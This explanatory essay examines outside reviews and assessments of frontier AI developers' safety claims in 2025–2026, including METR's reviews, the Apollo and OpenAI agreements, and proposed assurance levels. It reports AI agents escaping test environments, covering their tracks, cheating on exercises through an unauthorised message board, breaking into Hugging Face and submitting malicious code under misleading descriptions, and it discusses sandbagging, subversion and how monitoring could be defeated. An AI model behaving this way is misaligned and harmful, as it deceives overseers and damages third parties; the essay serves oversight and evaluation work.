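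METR agreed that the risk was low and agreed or mostly agreed with every supporting claim. It rated most of these claims for the quality of the information and the reasoning. It graded its objections by their effect on the main conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant issue cast real doubt on a supporting claim but did not overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue was likely to affect the conclusion itself. These grades are roughly similar to materiality in accounting, except that accountants judge materiality by the effect on readers' decisions. The final review lists nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. An earlier draft listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and Anthropic addressed many of them by revising its report.

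METR's main objection was that a model might act on simple bad motives without writing them down, so Anthropic's tests could miss them. This reduced METR's confidence only slightly, because the models had limited capabilities. Another significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of poisoning training data or sabotaging safety research. METR thought that current models might manage such sabotage if Anthropic took no precautions.

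METR describes the risk as "low" in the review's summary but "very low" in the body. It defines neither term, so readers can't tell whether the difference matters. Brundage and colleagues classify the review as an audit at AAL-1, the lowest of their proposed levels, but METR did not state a level.

### METR's reviews in 2026

METR reviewed two more Anthropic reports in the first half of 2026, both about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covers sabotage again. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, covers the risk of a catastrophe if the model automated scientific research.

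| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | Risk is low | Risk is "very low but not negligible" | Risk is very low, but the report's evidence does not establish this |
| Lowest agreement with any listed claim | "Mostly agree" | "Uncertain" | "Uncertain" |
| Cuts to the public version of Anthropic's report | Justified on balance; Anthropic added a summary of some missing details at METR's request | Five cuts; METR thought Anthropic could safely publish part of one passage | No specific cuts to judge, though much of the evidence was private |
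| Anthropic's control over the review | Checked it before publication and changed nothing | Could veto publication; METR reworded one minor point | Could veto publication; no changes |

METR's agreement became more conditional over the three reviews. In March, METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. It was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four key claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. It also objected to Anthropic's main evidence on the limits of the model's abilities, a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first said this was likely or already possible, and Anthropic counted their answers as negative only after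 following up.

METR also withdrew several objections in March because of private answers from Anthropic. For example, Anthropic's report had dismissed the results of one test as unreliable without giving the model's score. METR dropped this objection after Anthropic told it that the score was low. Readers have to take such exchanges on trust. In one private answer, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems with a test it had already published, which slightly reduced METR's confidence in the other experiments.

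In May, METR (2026) went further and said that on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. The survey was again the main problem. The lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1 percent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 49 percent. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated an important field of research.

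METR therefore agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic had shown this. An accountant asked whether the report supported its conclusion would probably have given an adverse opinion based on METR's findings. Yet Anthropic could truthfully announce that METR agreed the risk was very low. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, from October 2026, describes a similar split, in which METR questions a risk report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

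For each of the 2026 reports, METR published one review of the text it first received and another that accounted for revisions. In May, it based the second review on changes it expected Anthropic to make, whereas accountants would normally wait for the final text. METR promised an update if the actual changes affected its opinions.

Anthropic's veto over these reviews is a serious weakness, because readers can't know whether it would have allowed an unfavourable one. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if none appeared. METR wanted the company to control only the redaction of sensitive information, and later arrangements moved in that direction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several developers, none of which had the right to approve it. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level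 access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic agreed to let METR publish assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

Redactions can still leave readers with little to check. In November, METR published a separate study of how quickly AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who admitted that the company "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

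### The methodology review for gpt-oss

The outside review of OpenAI's retraining experiments on gpt-oss was narrower. OpenAI ran the experiments before the release because it could not revoke access once people had downloaded the model's weights. Few outside groups had the infrastructure to repeat the experiments, so OpenAI asked for a review of its methods instead.

The experiments tested whether an attacker could bring the model up to the "High" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, for either biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks. METR (2025) was one of the reviewers. OpenAI limited it to recommendations that would improve the testing, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR first saw a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations.

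| Type of recommendation | Number made | Number adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Draw out more of the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Run additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Reduce the risk | 1 | 0 |
| Provide other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI counts nine as adopted. The difference may be a request that METR regards as only partly addressed.

Several of the adopted recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the expert scores on the other three biology tests but not on this one, so the result could decide whether a model counted as "High". OpenAI replaced a faulty version of the test, reran it on all the models, and trained gpt-oss on laboratory instructions with deliberate errors.

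METR's request for clear criteria for "High" was still partly open. OpenAI first told METR that it made a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. METR could therefore comment on how OpenAI measured the model, but not on whether the measurements were below the thresholds.

METR's report mostly lists recommendations and what became of them, so it is closer to findings than to a conclusion. METR did not endorse the release or conclude that the model was safe, and it did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights or try to assess the model's abilities overall. OpenAI had the right to approve the text, and it asked METR to remove a comparison with a confidential early draft of the paper from the discussion of the missing criteria. METR says its conclusions did not change.

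### What Anthropic's policy requires

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that a web search found in December 2026 is version 3.4, in force since 8 July. It commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. An external review is compulsory only if the report meets both of these conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic must have concluded either that its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated research.
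- Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it.

The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can also request a review. Anthropic (2026) added this power in April. The Trust had not used it for the August 2026 risk report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes risk reports as "subject to review by independent external parties", which readers could easily take to mean that every report gets an external review.

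Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and outsiders may disagree. METR estimated in a November study that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish promised that the company would report on where it stood against its policy. Even if Anthropic agreed with Cotra, it would not have to commission a review of a lightly redacted risk report unless the Trust requested the review.

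When a review does take place, Anthropic sets these terms.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | They need experience of testing for dangerous capabilities and reasons to be candid. They may have no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. The Trust must approve them. |
| Access | They see the risk report with only the cuts that Anthropic needs for legal reasons. Different reviewers may read different sections. |
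| Time | Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. |
| Contents | They assess the information and the reasoning, explain any disagreements, and recommend ways to reduce risk. They also judge the redactions. |
| Publication | They may publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. |

The publication rule is a clear improvement on the veto METR accepted earlier in the year. The other terms are weaker. Thirty days is less than half the time METR's 2025 review took, and if several reviewers divide up the report, no outsider has to read the whole argument. The policy also sets no level of assurance and does not say how much of the evidence a reviewer must verify. It retains Anthropic's commitment to an outside review of its procedures about once a year, which is closer to checking claim B.

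### Flawed reasoning and missing evidence

An expert can find a bad argument in a risk report by reading the report. In the 2025 report, Anthropic treated the models' vulnerability to certain tricks as evidence that they could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that a model can be easy to trick and still be very capable. Anyone with the relevant expertise could have made this objection from the public text.

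Errors in the underlying facts are much harder to find. In its March 2026 review, METR criticised the employee survey but accepted that all five employees who had first given worrying answers had later changed them. Anthropic then disclosed, in correspondence for the next review, that one of the five had never directly answered the question. According to METR, the accurate result was that 15 participants thought the chance was below 50 percent and one had not said. METR missed this small error in its March review, although the survey was central to Anthropic's case and METR had specifically questioned it.

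Sometimes the developer doesn't know what is missing either. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests and answers. METR did not miss the gap, because it had not reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons. But a reviewer who worked only from the company's account of its safeguards would have had little chance of finding it. An evaluator with access to the server logs might have had a better chance. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that risk reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

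### Agreement with a risk level

A reviewer who agrees with a risk level has not necessarily verified the premises behind it. Suppose that a developer's conclusion rests on three premises and the reviewer is 90 percent sure of each. If the conclusion needs all three, and they are independent, the chance that they all hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, or about 73 percent.

If any one of them would be enough, the chance that at least one holds is

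1 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.999, or 99.9 percent.

A reader who sees "mostly agree" beside each premise can't tell which calculation applies unless the developer explains how the premises fit together. METR complained in 2025 that Anthropic had not made clear which evidence was critical. Premises can also fail together. In March 2026, METR found that Anthropic's arguments about three of the eight routes to sabotage relied on the same alignment assessment, so a flaw in that assessment would weaken all three.

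The reviewer may also agree for reasons unrelated to the developer's argument. METR gave weight to the absence of incidents while the public was using Opus 4.6. This is reasonable evidence about that model, but a reviewer would not have it for an unreleased model or one that only the developer's staff used.

### The case for expert judgement

The best defence of these reviews is that, for a new kind of risk, an expert's judgement may be the only conclusion available. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate their frequency, and developers and accountants have no agreed definition of "very low". If outside reviewers gave conclusions only where they could give reasonable or limited assurance, they could give none on the largest risks. They could publish findings without a conclusion, but then a regulator or a hospital would have to judge the overall risk with less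 expertise and access than the reviewer.

This defence is persuasive for the final step from the evidence to a level of risk, but many of the premises are ordinary facts. Someone can count the answers to a survey, or check the logs to confirm that monitoring software was running. An accounting firm could do this work as agreed-upon procedures before the expert review begins, so that the expert could concentrate on what the facts imply.

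Experts could do as METR did in May 2026 and say separately whether they accept the risk level and whether the developer's report establishes it. A second expert with the same access would give readers some idea of how much the conclusion depends on the reviewer. Anthropic's policy allows several reviewers but doesn't require any two of them to judge the same section.

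## Assessments carried out inside the company

The reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports worked mostly from material the company had prepared. An evaluator inside a company can also search the logs, run models the public has never used, and ask employees what happened. For claim B, that all 40 releases passed the written release check, such an evaluator could search the server records for a 41st release, which no outside tester could do.

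Outside groups carried out several assessments with this kind of access in 2026. Each time, the developer controlled which records, models and employees they could reach.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR asked whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which of their confidential details METR could publish.

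METR concluded that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. The first conclusion is easier to support. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks. The second conclusion is about what the agents could not do, and weak elicitation, rather than inability, could explain a poor performance. METR gave no level of assurance for either conclusion, and it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

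Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave the pilot without public notice. If five companies had joined and the one with the weakest safeguards had left, readers would have seen the same list of four, and the conclusion would have been too favourable.

METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It objected only to fairly important redactions, and it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. An accountant would instead ask whether the omitted claim was material to readers.

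### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned from six days on the company's premises. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice because of gaps in the data.

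The evaluators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. This was much less than METR had recommended for such investigations a few weeks earlier.

| Subject | What METR had recommended | What the investigators could do |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Establish which models took part and how their reasoning developed | Study about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July |
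| Safeguards | Establish which safeguards were active | Effectiveness of safeguards was out of scope |
| The models | Run the models involved | No access to the model behind most of the activity |
| Causes | Trace the behaviour to training | Out of scope |
| Worse behaviour | Find out whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances | Out of scope |

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the exercises, and that about 700 had joined the attack. These figures cover one week, but Greenblatt points out that OpenAI has since said that agents were using such boards from May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

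The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as "often-unreliable". The investigators relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, found the AI analysis "very credulous" about the reasons the attacking agents gave. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a misleading description. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second AI analyst suggested that the first had overstated the problem.

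Credulity is a particular problem for the finding that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Suppose that five transcripts contain such an attempt and that the AI analyst has a 40 percent chance of misreading each one. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses all five is

0.4^5 ≈ 0.01, or about 1 percent.

If all five agents gave the same excuse, and the model analyzing them has a 40 percent chance of believing it, the model will miss all five 40 percent of the time. Asking the same model to reread the transcripts might not help. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any, as Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports.

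Wijk and colleagues call their answers to the seven questions preliminary. They also state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. That is reassuring about the text, but readers probably lost more information to the limits on scope than to the redactions. OpenAI simultaneously published its own account of the whole two months, which the investigators had not seen and did not confirm, so the two documents do not form a single independent account.

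### AI research acceleration at Anthropic

METR spent much longer on its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic provided data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models, along with its own forecasts and interviews with staff. METR separately stated its confidence in each main answer, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

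| Question | METR's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Are Anthropic's models improving faster than between March 2024 and October 2025? | Yes, about twice as fast | Very uncertain; the true figure could be 1.3 to 3 times |
| Did faster growth in computing power cause this? | No | Confident |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | About 80 percent | Very uncertain |
| Will anything slow progress in the next 12 months? | METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle | Not confident; its understanding changed several times during the work |

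This is more informative than a single phrase such as "very low risk", because a reader can see which answers are firm. On a simple reading of the third answer, if the speed of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the speed without AI would have been 1.2.

Part of the evidence for the first answer was Anthropic's own index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees using the newest model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The employees had answered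 with little effort, and the company as a whole doesn't speed up as much as one person's work does.

Anthropic's redactions removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions on risk. It also published a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

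The redactions matter more here because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR's team also had some disagreements, according to the Associated Press. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence, but nobody outside the two organisations can examine it.

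### OpenAI's four agreements

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September 2026 by promising "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations and linked them to its commitments under the White House accord. The main terms below come from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, which thezvi quotes at length.

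| Assessor | Question | Access and time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
| METR | How did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward? | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
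| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests, and what do they miss? | Six weeks with selected models, tests and staff; a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal calculations reveal about faults in training? | Researchers placed at OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software |

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. thezvi compares the work to contracting, and it is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, or help with testing, than to a check on a safety claim. Transluce examines the tests, so a good result would support confidence in OpenAI's methods but would not show that any model is safe. According to thezvi, Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

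### Apollo's terms

Apollo's agreement is the closest of the four to an assurance engagement because it begins with specific claims. Apollo will assess four claims about "subversion", meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. Refuting each claim requires different evidence from supporting it.

| Claim | Evidence that would refute it | Evidence needed to support it |
|---|---|---|
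| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training tasks that rewarded a model for getting around a safeguard | A review of rewards across the training, including tasks that nobody suspected |
| Strong tests do not elicit subversion | One strong test in which the model subverts a safeguard | Many strong tests that the model does not recognise as tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One attempt in the logs | Complete logs and a reliable way to search them |
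| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A case of subversion in which the model's reasoning looks innocent | Deliberately constructed cases, as there may be few real ones |

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the other three. Each report will give the methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo limits the work to agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. For example, a finding of no subversion in the logs from September to December would not cover a model that OpenAI's staff began using in January.

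OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would reveal intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. Accountants would treat any important gap as a scope limitation. Apollo can describe the gap, but it will have to decide when a gap is too large for it to reach any conclusion.

A similar rule covers publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Suppose Apollo concludes that one training task taught a model to hide its mistakes. OpenAI couldn't remove that conclusion just because it was embarrassing, but it could ask Apollo to remove the description of the task. Readers would then know that the first claim had failed but couldn't judge how serious the failure was. Apollo may explain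 how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, so the public should at least learn that something important is missing.

The rule on employees' statements is stricter. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a model switched off a logging tool in August. Apollo can report this if the server records show it. If the records are missing and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

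Caution about hearsay is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken. But an attestation from OpenAI is only a written representation, and its value depends on its content. Readers can give considerable weight to an unfavourable attestation, because a company has little reason to confirm a false and damaging story, but they need other support for a favourable one.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to report a problem in confidence would therefore have little reason to go to Apollo. This weakens a favourable conclusion on the third claim in particular, because staff may know of incidents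 that nobody logged.

### Is this employee-level access?

OpenAI's "independent assessment" is not independent in any ordinary sense of the word. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

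thezvi reports that three former OpenAI safety researchers also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. They had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI had recently fired them in a dispute over sharing information with outsiders. They argue that the new arrangements make it easy for the company to hide problems.

OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. It told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that further assessments inside the company will follow. A phased start is reasonable, but OpenAI has not publicly committed to a date for providing the access that Altman promised.

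The narrow questions are less of a problem than the restrictions on evidence. Apollo is more likely to reach a well-supported conclusion on four specific claims than on whether OpenAI is safe. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Claim B is that kind of question, and an evaluator inside the company would be well placed to answer it.

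### What Anthropic has put in place

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams since October. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

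Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and evaluators may publicly challenge redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Because SecureBio is in the first tier, an unfavourable review could remain private. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

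The November study of AI acceleration is a poor guide to how the third tier will work, because it began earlier, under a separate agreement that let Anthropic redact anything non-public. Under the October terms, Anthropic can redact only information in narrow categories set in advance. Those terms won't really be tested until METR wants to publish something damaging that falls close to one of those categories.

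### Payment and independence

METR runs on donations and takes no fees, but the free access that developers give it can be worth a lot. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of AI processing at OpenAI's expense, and they couldn't have analysed the transcripts without it.

Other evaluators take fees. OpenAI offers outside assessors payment or free use of its models, and says no payment depends on the results. Anthropic is directly paying Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, for its work, according to The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

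METR refuses fees, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Accountants would call such ties a familiarity threat, and the objection is fair to raise about any evaluator in a field this small.

More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter in September setting out minimum conditions for evaluators inside AI companies. The conditions are that frontier developers do not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment depends on what the evaluators find. A fixed fee to Faculty would meet the payment condition. Whether Faculty meets the condition on other business depends on what other business Accenture has with Anthropic.

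The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has tried to turn such expectations into a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. These conditions govern the relationship between evaluator and developer, so an evaluator could meet them and still publish only findings. But they would give readers a common baseline for comparing agreements as different as Apollo's and Goodfire's.

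Keller Scholl criticises the way evaluators are funded, comparing them to credit rating agencies. Investors once paid these agencies to rate how likely borrowers were to repay their debts. From the 1970s, borrowers increasingly paid for the ratings, and a borrower that expected a poor rating from one agency could hire another. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their highest rating to many mortgage investments that later failed. AI developers also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator known for harsh conclusions may lose work. Unpaid evaluators face similar pressure because they need the developer's permission to do another evaluation.

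### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on whether these incentives matter comes from a two-year trial with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state required the plants to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor.

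The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system with four changes:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- other engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 percent.

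Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so incentives explain the difference better than skill or character. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

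The trial tested the four changes together, so it doesn't show how much central payment would achieve alone. The repeat measurements may have been essential, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee could still do careless work. AI evaluators could repeat measurements for claim A by having a second team send a fresh sample of prohibited requests through the same version of the filter and compare the failure rates.

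Gujarat's new audit system would be much harder to copy for a claim such as "training did not incentivise subversion", because nobody can quickly check it with a second reading. Another team would need similar access and perhaps months of work. A central fund also wouldn't determine which evaluators a company admits. Plants in the Gujarat system had to admit whichever auditor they were assigned, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can still choose whom to invite.

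## The AI Assurance Levels proposed for frontier developers

Outside evaluators worked under very different conditions in 2026. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 through an API for 10 business days, while Apollo's agreement puts six people inside OpenAI for four months. Readers have no common scale for how far to trust the results. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed one with four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits of companies whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best available.

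An auditor reaches a higher level by taking less on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor believes most of what the company says, and at AAL-4 the auditor assumes the company will cheat whenever it can.

### Abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because a true result about one part can mislead readers about the rest. They call this mistake an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

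| Error | True result | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio blindness | The filter on the public chatbot lets through fewer than 1 in 100 prohibited requests. | One large customer has a preview of the next model with no filter. |
| Configuration drift | The filter passed its test in March. | In April, the developer relaxed the filter for some users without changing the model. |
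| Non-compositional safety | The model refuses to write a complete cyberattack. | When it works as an agent, the same model carries out harmless-looking steps that add up to one. |
| Boundary mismatch | Attackers can't get past the controls on the developer's API. | The model's weights sit on a poorly protected research server, and a thief could run them without the filter. |

Errors can also exaggerate a danger. A model with worrying abilities may pose little risk inside a product with strong controls, so testing the model alone would make the company look worse than it is.

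To avoid these errors, an auditor has to examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Auditors at the lower levels have time for only part of this. An AAL-1 auditor looks at one system and rules out few of the four errors.

### The four levels

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | Forecast readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, "limited" | A few weeks to a few months | One system through an API, in several versions and with safety filters on or off; an organisation chart; the company's written representations | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already achievable |
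| AAL-2, "moderate" | Months at least | Several systems, with a partial view of their internal workings; samples of training and test logs; unredacted safety cases; incident records; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, "high" | Several years | Every model in full; training data; detailed records of computing; any process, decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
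| AAL-4, "very high" | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs from the hardware, and inspections of buildings at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At **AAL-1**, the auditor runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities, does limited red-teaming, reads documents the company supplies and interviews a few key people. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, a three-week evaluation finds no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An auditor at this level can find abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures in safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. The auditor can't detect abilities that only sophisticated elicitation reveals, gaps between the paperwork and what staff do, undisclosed systems, or deliberate concealment.

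An AAL-1 auditor could test claim A, that the filter lets through fewer than 1 in 100 prohibited requests, by sending such requests and counting how many get through. For claim B, that all 40 releases passed the written release check, the auditor would rely mostly on the company's statement.

At **AAL-2**, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats some of the company's internal tests, red-teams the systems at length, and uses its partial view of a model's internals to look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). It also reads release checklists and decision records, and asks staff in different departments how decisions are really made. To guard against configuration drift, it builds a statistical signature of the model it tested and checks that customers are getting the same model.

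This work can expose negligence, cherry-picked test results and policies that staff ignore, but only in the areas the auditor examines. The auditor assumes that those areas are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it, so it could miss a secret training run, a long-running cover-up or a sophisticated fraud. In the example conclusion, the auditor has reproduced the company's capability tests and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", which covers only one release. For claim B, the auditor would need the same evidence for all 40 releases or would have to accept the risks of sampling.

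At **AAL-3**, everything the company does is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it. A lead auditor stays for years and brings in specialists. Software monitors the models for changes in behaviour, and the auditors review training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen. The auditors can detect most concealment and corner-cutting.

In the example conclusion, the auditors have "continuous visibility into all major training runs and deployments" and can use computing records to rule out any undisclosed run above an agreed size. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, and reliable records account for 8.8 million of them. A hidden run could have used at most 200,000 chip-days. If the agreed size is 500,000 chip-days, the auditors can rule out a hidden run above it without knowing what the missing chip-days were for. The company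 could still have used them for smaller jobs, such as retraining a finished model to remove its safeguards.

The auditors still assume that the monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. A company could defeat them by compromising the monitoring, colluding with others, or using hardware tampered with before delivery.

Brundage and colleagues based **AAL-4** on arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat. They intended it for uses such as checking an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Several independently chosen teams watch the company continuously. They make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power. Another team attacks the verification system to see whether it can be fooled.

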